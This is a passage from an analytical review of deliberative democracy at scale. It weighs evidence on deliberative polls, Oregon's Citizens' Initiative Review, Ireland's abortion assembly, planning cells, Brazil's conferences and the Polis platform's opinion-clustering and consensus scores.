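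The best-known objection to deliberation, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment in which small groups of French citizens discussed their president and American foreign aid. They had mildly favoured the president and mildly distrusted the United States, and after talking they did both more strongly. One cause, according to Sunstein (2000), is that members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging consensus.

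Several features of deliberative polls work against polarisation. Random assignment mixes people who disagree, the briefing gives arguments for both sides, and no group has to reach a verdict. Across 21 polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, a group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45 per cent of 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. On average, opinion moved very slightly towards the middle. These figures make strong polarisation unlikely, though discussion may not have caused the slight move towards the middle, since opinion in control groups also drifts.

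The answer also depends on what counts as polarisation. In the climate poll, participants who already leaned slightly towards action moved further in that direction, which is polarisation in Sunstein's sense. The parties still ended up closer together because participants on the other side made a larger shift towards action.

Organisers who expand the method could easily lose the protection that diverse groups provide. In a district where 90 per cent of people lean the same way, 35 per cent of randomly drawn groups of ten would contain no dissenter, and groups of friends or neighbours would be even less likely to include one. Fishkin and colleagues would like whole electorates to use their platform, but they acknowledge that they still need to find out how much diversity a group needs.

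### Do higher-status members get their way?

Critics also expect men, graduates and the well-off to dominate any discussion. Siu, who helps to run Stanford's deliberative polls, replies that inequalities of skill and status do not lead to unequal influence when the discussion has the right structure. In the 21 polls, groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male members slightly less than half the time, and the same was true for better-educated and richer members.

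This is good evidence against a general pattern of domination, but weak evidence about individual groups, because domination in some could cancel out resistance in others. The measure also cannot detect that a group ignored its poorer members if they held the same opinions as the richer ones.

Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, distinguish between equality as equal speaking time and equality as a piece of information having the same influence whoever mentions it. They report an experiment by Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues in which women's disadvantage was much smaller when a group with a large majority of women decided by majority vote, and also when a group with few women had to decide unanimously. A deliberative poll needs neither voting rule because its groups reach no verdict, but many other bodies must reach one.

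A speaking queue deals with interruptions and long speeches, but it can't make others take a speaker seriously, and it doesn't ensure that everyone speaks. In *Shaping Our Future*, for example, 28 per cent of participants stayed silent on a typical proposal.

### Was it the discussion or the briefing?

Unlike controls, participants read a briefing, listen to experts and talk to one another. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of all three, without separating the effect of reading from that of discussion. This matters for scale because sending a leaflet to a million households is much cheaper than organising 100,000 conversations.

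A slanted briefing would also make the process unfair, because it would reach every group. In the climate poll, nearly every change went in one direction. Fishkin and colleagues stress that the briefing gave arguments for and against each proposal and that the expert panels were balanced. The changes may reflect the facts, but a subtle bias would have produced the same pattern.

Two findings suggest that the briefing does not fully explain the changes. In New Haven, the rankings changed mainly during the event, although the event included the expert sessions. In *Shaping Our Future*, groups moved by different amounts depending on what their own members had said. A direct test would randomly assign some people to the briefing alone, others to discussion alone, and others to both.

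### A year later

Changes of opinion may also fade, but participants in the climate poll still differed from controls when Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both again in October 2022, just before the congressional elections. Participants who said that climate mattered more to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while among controls there was hardly any such link. Participants who rated climate most important were 10 per cent more likely than similar controls to support Democratic control, and those to whom it did not matter were 23 per cent less likely than similar controls to do so. Participants and controls showed no such difference on crime or threats to democracy, which participants had not discussed.

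Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the event produced more deliberative voters, who connect their opinions on policy with their choice of party. Any effect a year after a single event is striking. But the researchers asked about preferences, not actual votes, and the event may have changed how important participants considered climate. Participants and controls who gave climate the same rating in 2022 may therefore have differed before the event.

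A further analysis suggests that increases in knowledge and in belief about climate change still helped to explain how much weight participants gave the issue a year later. The effect of increased worry was no longer distinguishable from zero.

How much fading matters depends on the purpose of the poll. A government that wants considered advice can use the answers people give at the end of the weekend, but a programme that aims to change how millions of people vote needs the effect to last until election day.

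### Why a changed opinion may not be a better one

A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but it could show the same of a misleading film. Myers and Mendelberg point out that opinions can change because of manipulation, prejudice, or a discussion that dwells only on what the majority already knows. Conversely, people may learn a great deal and discover that they were right all along. In a chapter on opinion change, Lindell cites studies in which less knowledgeable participants changed their opinions more, which could mean that they learned more or deferred more to others.

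Researchers can check whether deliberation improves opinions on questions of fact. More participants in the climate poll accepted that human emissions cause warming, which is true. But this does not settle how much a country should spend to prevent warming. The natural standard for judging opinions on that question is what each person would think with full information and unlimited time, which nobody can observe. Some researchers have instead tested whether each person's opinions become more consistent with one another. The results that Myers and Mendelberg review are mixed, with a modest gain in one set of American forums and no reliable gain across five British deliberative polls. Greater consistency would be only weak evidence of better opinions, because a dogmatist's opinions can also be perfectly consistent.

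The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose objection Fishkin and colleagues discuss, argues that if deliberation greatly changes a panel's views, many people outside it will disagree with its conclusions and will not feel that it represents them. Fishkin and colleagues answer that the panel shows what outsiders would think under the same conditions, but they concede that most outsiders will probably never have heard of it.

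## Small bodies that advise or prepare a decision by the whole public

A panel can influence the wider public only if people hear about its conclusions, and few people hear about deliberative polls. Some governments therefore connect a small deliberative body to a ballot or to a chain of larger meetings. Others commission reports from hundreds or thousands of citizens at once but leave the decision to officials. The table gives one case of each kind.

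| Route | Case | People who deliberated | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's findings go to every voter | Oregon, from 2010 | 20 to 24 per ballot measure | Voters |
| Assembly, then a referendum | Ireland, 2016 to 2018 | 99 | Voters |
| Parallel groups report to government | Bavaria, 2001 to 2002 | 425 in 18 groups | State government |
| One day of many tables and a vote | New York, 2002 | More than 4,000 | Public authorities |
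| Local meetings elect delegates | Brazil, 2003 to 2011 | About 7 million in 82 conferences | Government and Congress |

### A page in every voter's pamphlet

In Oregon, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to a statewide vote. Voters may then face several complicated measures at once, with misleading advertising as their main source of information. Oregon tried out a remedy, the Citizens' Initiative Review, in 2010 and made it permanent by law in 2011. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, describe how it works:

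1. Organisers draw about two dozen registered voters by lot, with quotas so that they match the electorate in age, sex, ethnicity, education, place of residence, party and voting history.
2. For up to five days, the panel studies one measure. It hears campaigners from both sides and chooses expert witnesses to question.
3. The panel writes a single page with its main factual findings and the best arguments for and against the measure.
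4. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet that it sends to registered voters before the election.

In 2012, for example, a panel examined a measure to allow private casinos. It found that economists disagreed about the long-term effects and that private casinos could take revenue from casinos run by Native American tribes. Seventeen of the 24 panellists opposed the measure, and the page included both sides' reasons.

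The evidence that such pages inform voters is unusually good because it comes from randomised experiments. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results for 13 reviews in five American states. In the last month before each election, researchers randomly varied which information voters saw, then asked them whether claims about the measure were true. In all, 10,872 voters judged 82 claims.

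Voters who did not see the panel's page answered correctly 44 per cent of the time. Reading the page raised this by about 10 percentage points, although the paper also reports about 60 per cent for readers, which would imply a gain of 16. On some of the measures, voters who read only the panel's page were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who read only the official guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

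The effect was small, averaging 0.18 standard deviations, and varied from claim to claim. Of the 69 claims with enough answers for a separate test, 21 showed a clear improvement after a correction for the number of tests, and none showed a clear decline.

The researchers also showed the page to people who might never have looked at it otherwise. In a 2012 telephone survey of 800 likely voters, Knobloch and colleagues found that 53 per cent of those who had voted had read the page on casinos, and 44 per cent had read the page on a second measure, about corporate tax refunds and school funding. If 44 per cent of an electorate reads a page and each reader's accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy in the whole electorate rises by about 4 points. The true figure may be lower because the survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, according to the slides *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*, and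 people who agree to answer questions about politics are probably more likely than others to read a voters' pamphlet.

The best evidence of an effect on votes comes from the first panel, in 2010, which considered Measure 73, a proposal for longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and drunk driving. Gastil (2017), in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, reports that 67 to 73 per cent of voters supported the measure in September. The panellists found consequences that even its sponsors had not fully considered, and opposed it by 21 to 3. In an experiment, reading the panel's page doubled the share of voters who at least leaned against the measure, which still passed.

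A separate telephone survey found an equally strong link between reading the page and opposing the measure. Without the experiment, this link would have been weak evidence that the page changed voters' minds, because those who already doubted long sentences may have been more likely to look for a critical analysis.

The scheme's future depends on money and on having measures to review. Oregon law requires the commission that runs it to determine before each general election whether it can afford the panels (Public.Law, *ORS 250.149*). The Oregon Secretary of State (2026) still lists the commission in the rules for the pamphlet. But in November 2026 Oregon had no citizens' initiative on the ballot for the first time since 1966 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness*).

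### An assembly before a referendum

The Oregon panels review a text somebody else wrote, whereas a citizens' assembly in Ireland helped decide whether to hold a vote and what it would be about. The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, and a 1983 amendment had in effect banned abortion. In 2016, the government asked an assembly of 99 citizens and an appointed chair to consider the amendment. Recruiters went door to door to fill quotas for sex, age, social class and region.

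The assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members heard experts, campaigners and personal testimony, and discussed what they had heard at tables with trained facilitators. They then voted by secret ballot to recommend a much more liberal law than commentators had expected. A parliamentary committee largely followed their recommendations and called for a referendum. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters approved the change, according to Carnegie UK. Three years earlier, 62 per cent had approved same-sex marriage after an earlier deliberative body, the Convention on the Constitution, had considered it.

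Polls suggest that public opinion moved too little for the assembly to have created the majority for repealing the amendment. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 1,029 adults in early 2017, while the assembly was still meeting, in which 62 per cent already wanted repeal. Support averaged 65 per cent across thirteen later polls, almost exactly the final result.

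Farrell and colleagues argue that the assembly mattered in other ways. Well-funded opponents had turned opinion around in earlier Irish referendums on moral questions, so a lead in the polls did not guarantee victory. The assembly may also have given politicians the confidence to call a vote and propose a more liberal law. These effects are plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can observe the same referendum without an assembly.

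People who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, but this does not show that the assembly influenced them, because they may have been more liberal or more interested in politics to begin with. *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates* (Suiter and Reidy, 2019) compares three Irish referendums and finds that people's votes matched their basic values more closely when a deliberative body had met beforehand. But the referendums also differed in subject, and people can connect their values to a vote on abortion or marriage more easily than to a vote on a technical question. An LSE blog post compares how well informed voters were, but acknowledges that its figure for an earlier referendum covers only people who voted No.

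The assembly's membership was also skewed. On the first weekend, only 5 per cent of members opposed changing the constitution in general, compared with 22 per cent of the public. On the third weekend, when the organisers first allowed researchers to ask about abortion, 9 per cent of members opposed changing the law, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Two weekends of discussion might have caused the difference on abortion, but discussion is less likely to explain the difference on the first weekend. Farrell and colleagues suspect that many conservatives declined to take part because they felt out of step with the national mood, a problem that demographic quotas cannot fix.

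Over the remaining weekends, members who had been undecided moved mostly towards a more liberal position. The study had no control group, and newspapers were covering the subject heavily, so the shift may have come partly from the wider debate.

### Parallel groups that report to government

Germany has a longer tradition of mini-publics that advise officials without a ballot. The sociologist Peter Dienel developed the planning cell there in the 1970s. A cell has about 25 people, drawn by lot and paid to attend for several days. They hear from experts and discuss each topic in changing groups of five, so that nobody can dominate the same people throughout. Several cells follow the same programme, and the organisers combine their recommendations in a "citizens' report" for the public body that commissioned it.

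In 2001 and 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis, the state of Bavaria commissioned a report on consumer protection from 425 citizens in 18 cells. With this many cells, organisers can check whether they agree. If each cell were as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, 15 or more of the 18 would support it only about once in 265 attempts. Such broad agreement would therefore be unlikely to depend on who sat in which cell, but it could still result from the briefing, which is the same for every cell.

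In the simulation by Berger and colleagues, representatives of the cells carried the strongest reasons into a second discussion. Planning cells rely heavily on the staff who write the report to pass on such reasons. The report then goes to officials, and most citizens may never see it. Its influence on policy is also hard to measure. A ministry can adopt only the recommendations it already liked, and a later comparison would still show that it had followed much of the citizens' advice.

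### Hundreds of tables in one hall

The 21st Century Town Hall Meeting, created by the American organisation AmericaSpeaks, brings the groups together in one place for a day. About ten people sit at each table with a facilitator and a computer. They send their ideas to a central team, which looks for common themes and puts them on large screens within minutes. Everyone then votes on the themes with a keypad.

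The best-known example took place in New York in July 2002, when more than 4,000 people discussed six plans for rebuilding the World Trade Center site. They found the plans unambitious and too crowded with offices. The authorities dropped all six and invited new designs.

The meeting probably contributed to this decision, but architects and newspapers also attacked the plans that same week. To separate these influences, we would need to know what the authorities would have done without the meeting.

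The central team also has considerable power. If 400 tables each send in two ideas, the team has to reduce 800 messages to perhaps ten themes while the participants wait. The keypad vote shows which of the ten are popular, but participants cannot vote for an idea that the team overlooked. Participants also choose to come, so they are not a random sample, even if organisers advertise among groups that rarely attend public meetings.

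### Local meetings that elect delegates

Brazil's national policy conferences admit far more people. Anyone can attend the local meetings, which debate proposals and elect delegates to a state conference. The state conferences elect delegates to a national one, which considers the proposals from the earlier stages. Ordinary citizens, campaign groups and officials take part. *Latin America's democratic innovations at scale* (Pogrebinschi, 2026) cites government figures of about seven million participants in 82 conferences between 2003 and 2011, an average of about 85,000 per conference, though people who attended several may be counted more than once.

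Some recommendations became national law, notably on food security and on policies for women and minorities. Earlier research by Pogrebinschi and others also links the conferences to redistributive policies. But a government that plans to pass a law on food is more likely to call a conference about food, so a match between recommendations and legislation doesn't show that the conference led to the law.

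Election in stages can also distort opinion. Suppose 27 people meet in nine groups of three, with three groups in each of three states. Each group elects one delegate by majority. The three delegates in each state then send one of their number to the capital, where the majority decides. A proposal can win with only eight supporters, or 30 per cent, if two of the states each have two groups with two supporters. With many very large groups, just over one eighth of the people could be enough. This extreme case becomes much less likely if each meeting sends several delegates in proportion to the support for each side.

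Election also makes the national conference harder for a well-organised group to control than a single open meeting, because the group would have to fill halls in towns all over the country instead of just one.

### Does openness reconcile deliberation with mass participation?

Pogrebinschi draws a general claim from these and other Latin American cases. Large numbers of people can take part without losing what is valuable about deliberation, she argues, if a process combines three features:

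- open participation, which lets any interested person or organisation join at one stage or more;
- sequential deliberation, in which different groups revisit and revise the same proposals over several stages;
- institutionalised collaboration, meaning organised contact between citizens, civil society groups, experts and the officials who will write or carry out the policy.

Deliberation at scale may not have to begin with a lottery. A database of Latin American schemes from 1990 to 2020 contains 1,602 that rely mainly on deliberation, but the region held at most ten mini-publics chosen by lot in that period.

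Pogrebinschi examines two types of process. In multilevel policymaking, such as the Brazilian conferences, later stages build on earlier ones. In participatory planning, officials and citizens combine contributions from workshops, expert groups and online consultations into a long-term plan. In Santa Tecla, El Salvador, 650 people at 44 round tables helped draw up a ten-year plan in 2002. By 2010 the city had carried out 378 projects, and 63 per cent of them reportedly followed the original proposals. An assembly of elected neighbourhood representatives and public officials monitored progress.

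Other cases were less successful. Ecuador held open workshops on nine bills about food between 2010 and 2012, with at least 15,000 participants, but parliament did not pass all of them, and critics complained that contact with civil society was irregular. Costa Rica began a participatory process for a new water law in 2002 but still has its 1942 law. In Chile, more than 4,000 people contributed to an energy plan, but turnout at some of the forums was low. Across the region, 72 per cent of the planning processes produced some kind of decision and 13 per cent produced a binding one. Half of the processes that were meant to lead to a policy did so.

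These figures show that open processes can be very large and sometimes lead to policy, but it is harder to show that the three features are responsible. Pogrebinschi calls the features necessary but not sufficient. Testing whether a feature is necessary would require similar processes without it, and both types of process include openness and several rounds or sites of discussion more or less by definition. The figure of one half also has no baseline, such as the share of plans that governments adopt when they consult nobody.

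The study also infers the quality of deliberation mainly from the design. People have three chances to improve a proposal that passes through three meetings, but only records of the discussions could show whether they exchanged reasons or just voted. *Case study Latin America* (2022), a report for the European Partnership for Democracy, acknowledges that such schemes rest on "a more minimalist notion of deliberation". Pogrebinschi herself notes that proposals can drop out as they move up the levels, and that it is hard to trace anyone's influence on a plan with many sources.

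### Lafont's objection to following a panel

Cristina Lafont's objection to mini-publics concerns what citizens owe to a panel they did not sit on. It applies even if the panel reasons well and mirrors the population perfectly. Warren (2020), in *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies*, sets out her case before criticising it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. They have a basic interest in not having to obey laws that, in their own judgement, violate fundamental rights.
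2. Equal power does not satisfy this interest. A person can have exactly the same influence as everyone else and still have to obey a law that nobody has justified to them.
3. Citizens can let others decide for them without giving up self-government, but only if they have good reason to expect decisions they could endorse and can hold the decision-makers to account.
4. Elected representatives can meet these conditions, because voters can learn their positions and remove them at the next election.
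5. A mini-public does not. Its members have no programme and never face re-election, and once deliberation has changed their views, their resemblance to the public gives outsiders little reason to expect agreement.
6. A rule that the public must follow a mini-public's verdict therefore demands blind deference, which is incompatible with self-government.

Lafont still supports mini-publics "for shaping public opinion, not political decisions". A panel can draw attention to a neglected problem or publish arguments that other citizens judge for themselves. The Oregon reviews and the Irish assembly fit this description, since voters made the final decision. Her objection applies fully to proposals for a legislative chamber chosen by lot and to any panel whose recommendations automatically become law.

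The weakest step is the claim that citizens have no good reason to trust a panel. If a tenant knows that a third of the panel were tenants, and that they heard both sides, the tenant has some evidence that the result takes tenants' interests into account. This evidence is weaker than a representative's voting record, and it depends on the panel actually resembling the public. An Irish opponent of abortion could fairly have objected that people with that view were under-represented.

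### Warren's reply

Mark Warren, a political theorist, shares Lafont's ideal of self-government but thinks a large society cannot do without shortcuts. People already leave decisions to courts, juries, government agencies, campaign groups and airline pilots. Nobody has time to take part in more than a few of the decisions that affect them. Warren therefore thinks we should distinguish warranted from unwarranted deference.

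On this account, trust is warranted when people have already judged that someone's interests or values match their own and can start checking again if that trust is betrayed. This lets people save their attention for the questions they care about most. Someone who follows school policy closely might leave water policy to a panel of citizens like them, while a neighbour does the reverse. Warren thinks mini-publics suit this role because their members resemble the public.

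Warren also argues that Lafont misidentifies the problem. People who obey a law because the police will enforce it are responding to power rather than deferring, blindly or otherwise. Warren sees the real danger as unjustified coercion, which can come from an elected parliament as easily as from a panel. Very few mini-publics can coerce anyone, since almost all of them advise voters or officials. Warren knows of no evidence that they discourage wider debate, and cites some research indicating that they encourage it.

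This is a good defence of advisory panels, but Lafont accepts those as well. It is less convincing for panels that make binding decisions. Warren's account of warranted trust requires that people can withdraw it, and they can't remove the members of a panel that has already disbanded after five weekends. Citizens could keep some control if they could force a referendum on a panel's decision, or if parliament had to confirm it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether somebody outside the panel can overrule it.

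Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, argues that people who read an Oregon panel's page learn from it and then make up their own minds, instead of copying the panel's verdict. The knowledge gains in the pooled experiments fit this view, except in the case of Measure 73. In the pooled analysis, that panel's page was the only one of the 13 that did not improve readers' knowledge, yet it turned many of them against the measure. The original study, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, did find an effect on knowledge. If the pooled result is right, some readers may have opposed the measure simply because 21 of the 24 panellists did. Warren could call this warranted trust, while Lafont could see it as the deference she warns about. An experiment could test whether readers are learning from the panel or copying it by showing some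 voters the panel's reasons without its vote and others the vote without the reasons.

### Conversation as mass deliberation

Other theorists think the public already deliberates through millions of everyday conversations. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work inspired much of deliberative theory, described how newspapers and coffee houses once created a public that could discuss politics. The more recent version relies on networks. If Ana talks to Ben and Ben later talks to Cleo, Ana's argument can reach Cleo even if the two women never meet. Since people's circles overlap, an argument could in principle reach a whole country without any organiser.

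The approach replaces the usual standards for a good discussion with looser ones. People count as included if their arguments can reach others through intermediaries. They can expect an answer only from those they talk to directly, because a reply from someone further along the chain may never get back to them. Equality depends on the whole network and not just on how many friends each person has, since someone with few friends may know a person with many.

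Its supporters have evidence that political talk crosses party lines more often than complaints about echo chambers suggest. In the 2020 American National Election Study, only 15 per cent of respondents said that nearly all or almost none of their friends and family were Republicans. Minozzi and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans mostly discuss politics with people they would be talking to anyway and seldom choose them for their opinions.

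A mixed circle of friends only gives people an opportunity to exchange reasons, and surveys of who talks to whom do not record what they say. Long chains of conversation are also unreliable. Facebook calculated in 2016 that its users were on average 3.57 degrees of separation apart, but Moussaïd and colleagues found in 2017 that information becomes distorted after about three retellings. If each person passes an argument on half the time, it survives three retellings only one time in eight. Having many separate chains improves the odds that an argument gets through, but favours arguments that people enjoy repeating.

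Everyday conversation also does not end in a decision, but it contributes to one when a vote follows, as in a referendum campaign. It can then spread a mini-public's findings. Oregon voters who never open the pamphlet may still hear about the panel's findings from someone who did. The experiments did not measure this, so the page may have informed people who never read it, or the findings may equally have reached them in a garbled form.

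### Do people outside the panel accept its conclusions?

Warren reports that citizens who know about mini-publics tend to regard them as trustworthy. The Oregon survey suggests weaker trust. About two thirds of those who had read a panel's page found it helpful, but people who used the pamphlet placed only "a little" trust in the page, about as much as in the state's explanation of a measure and estimate of its cost. Trust also affects how much voters learn. In the pooled experiments, those who believed that ordinary people can solve problems by talking gained more knowledge from the page than those who doubted it.

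These results don't show whether people would accept a panel's decision that they disliked. An Oregon voter who distrusts a panel can ignore its page and vote the other way, as a majority did on Measure 73. In Ireland, 66 per cent of voters decided against the opponents of abortion, so those opponents didn't have to accept a decision made by the panel's 99 members. Both places therefore tested whether people find a panel useful, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would obey it.

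Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) came closer to this question in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, a survey of 15 western European countries. Support for citizens' assemblies was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence, and a low opinion of political elites. Support also depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted, so someone who likes the idea in a survey may think differently after losing. In a stricter test, researchers would tell people about a real decision that went against their views, randomly vary whether they are told that a panel, a parliament or a referendum made it, and ask whether they accept it.

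## Platforms that collect and sort the opinions of thousands

Even a famous panel leaves almost everyone out of the discussion. Online platforms can admit anyone who wants to take part, because people write and respond in their own time. But somebody still has to read what thousands of people have written and turn it into something a government can act on.

### The reading bottleneck

In 2019, the French government responded to the Yellow Vest protests with the Great National Debate. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* describes it as a low-tech attempt to involve millions of citizens in structured deliberation over two months. In her view, it added a third track to Habermas's two tracks of formal institutions, such as parliament, and informal public debate.

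The debate's website alone collected almost two million contributions, and thousands of local meetings produced reports as well. At one minute each, the online contributions would take one full-time reader about 17 years. Two hundred readers could finish in a month, but each would see only half a per cent of the material, and somebody would then have to merge 200 summaries. President Emmanuel Macron followed the debate with tax cuts and a citizens' assembly on climate policy. With so much material, it is hard to show that either measure came from what people had written.

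Landemore suggests two ways to approximate deliberation by a whole population. Many people could work on different parts of a question while algorithms handle the data, or many assemblies drawn by lot could expose their members to the full range of views over time.

### How Polis sorts people and statements

Polis, a platform that dates from 2012, avoids much of the reading by having participants judge one another's statements. A consultation, which Polis calls a conversation, works as follows:

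1. The organiser writes some opening statements, usually about two dozen, and invites people to take part.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass.
3. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone.
4. Software groups people who vote alike and ranks the statements by their support across the groups.

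The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In this invented example, 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass.

| | Build a high barrier | Publish the flood maps | Charge riverside homes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | no vote |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cleo | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | no vote | 1 | 1 |

Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, which is 1/3 in both cases here. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. To form groups, it puts a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps.

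*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether the standard grouping method suits this purpose. Filling in missing votes with averages can also mislead. Dan voted as Cleo did on the two statements they both saw, but in the completed table he is closer to Ana, because each of them has an average vote in place of a real one.

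### A score for agreement across groups

A simple count of supporters would let the largest group decide the ranking. Polis instead estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies these estimates. If *A* members of a group agree and *N* vote, the estimate for that group is (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2). With two groups, the score is

score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

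Suppose the town has a group of 80 voters and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a high barrier | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80 | 79/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Publish the flood maps | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

The flood maps rank higher although they have ten fewer supporters. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, presents the score in *Group Informed Consensus* as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. Even a small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well. The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimate at one half when nobody has voted. By the formula, a new statement therefore scores 0.25 and outranks the barrier with its 80 supporters.

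Multiplying the groups' approval rates also favours the smaller group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, consider groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement with 60 supporters. If 60 per cent of each group supports it, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the supporters are 30 of the 70 and all of the 30, the product is about 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the even split would score higher, at 0.6 against 0.43.

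*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that the most widely approved statements may concern less relevant parts of a discussion. For example, almost anyone in a town can support publishing a map, but that agreement doesn't settle whether to build a barrier.

### How much the software shapes the result

The number of opinion groups that Polis reports depends partly on how the software calculates them, though press reports often present it as a discovery about the public. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined the records of 119 Polis conversations and found that the software can report only two to five groups, so it reports at least two even when opinions form a single cluster. Each new calculation also starts from the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number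 changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but the number used affects any score that is calculated by multiplying across groups.

Missing votes are a more serious problem for the ranking. In a typical Polis dataset, people have cast only about 15 per cent of the votes there would be if everyone voted on every statement. To test the effect, Blair and colleagues took complete approval ballots from French voters in the 2002 and 2007 presidential elections, hid some of the votes, and compared the resulting rankings of candidates with those from the complete ballots. Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's ordering of statements would produce, and few votes were visible, the ranking tended to run opposite to the true one.

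The score could go wrong even with complete data. In 2007, 47 per cent of these voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, with support from across the political range, but Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12 because of how it had divided the voters. The test used votes on candidates, whereas Polis uses votes on statements, and Blair and colleagues grouped the voters in one step instead of gradually as Polis does. Still, the test reproduces the shortage of votes in real conversations.

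Their alternative scores each statement without sorting people into fixed groups. It takes every other statement in turn, divides people into those who approve of it and those who do not, and measures how well the statement being scored connects the two sides. The average over all these divisions is higher when a statement's supporters disagree with one another about other things. The ranking stayed stable when most votes were missing.

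Polis also chooses which statements people see. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write in *Polis* that it gives priority to statements that are new, help place a participant on the map, or may build consensus. Gelauff worked out from the source code that, after ten votes, a statement everyone supports has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one everyone opposes. A minority's proposal can therefore nearly disappear if the first ten people to see it belong to the majority.

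Organisers also have a large influence, because the ranking covers only the statements they approve. In 112 of the conversations, they rejected 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, and Polis does not tell people what happened to theirs. Some moderation is unavoidable, since some submissions are duplicates or irrelevant.

### What governments did with the results

The best-known case is vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists set up in Taiwan after the Sunflower Movement's protests of 2014. In 2015 it used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Blair and colleagues report that Polis informed national ride-sharing policy. However, the consultation also used several other tools, so Polis's own contribution is hard to isolate. Participedia's *Polis* (2023) adds that the developers made the software open source in 2016 at the request of Taiwan's government.

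A later vTaiwan round was much smaller. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei guided by the online results. Polis reported five opinion groups, its maximum, with an average of about 21 voters each. The researchers measured how the 44 volunteers' opinions changed during the workshop, which does not show whether the consultation affected the law.

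In early 2025, the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents how the area should develop over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to sort and summarise the ideas. The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, or about 3 per cent of the total. The results were advisory, so officials did not have to adopt even the most popular proposals.

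Austria connected Polis to a mini-public in 2022, when more than 5,000 people took part in five conversations whose results went to the national climate assembly. Organisations other than governments have also used the platform. The AI company Anthropic, for example, used it to ask a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans for principles that its language models should follow. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants. The largest had more than 33,000 and helped Aufstehen, a new left-wing movement in Germany, find out what its supporters wanted.

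In all these cases, someone else decided what to do with the results, whose influence is as hard to measure as that of the planning cells' reports.

### A short list that represents everyone

Officials can learn little about where people disagree from a ranking of widely accepted statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that Polis also identifies statements that distinguish each group, by comparing how its members vote with how everyone else does. But the final selection may not reflect how many people hold each opinion, and it can include only statements that somebody wrote.

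Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new statements and a voting procedure to choose among them. If *n* people are to share a list of *k* statements, each statement should speak for *n*/*k* people. The procedure works as follows:

1. Find a statement, and *n*/*k* people to go with it, such that even the least satisfied of these people rates it as highly as possible.
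2. Put the statement on the list and set those people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has *k* statements.

The resulting guarantee is called balanced justified representation. It rules out cases where *n*/*k* or more people would all give some statement at least a certain rating, but each gives a lower rating to the statement the procedure assigned them.

To see why, suppose a list of five statements has to represent 100 people, and 20 of them would each give at least 5 points to a statement that isn't on the list. When the procedure set aside the first of these 20, all of them were still available, so it could have chosen their statement. It would have chosen another only if all of the other statement's supporters gave it at least 5 points. The first person set aside therefore has a statement on the list worth at least 5 points to them.

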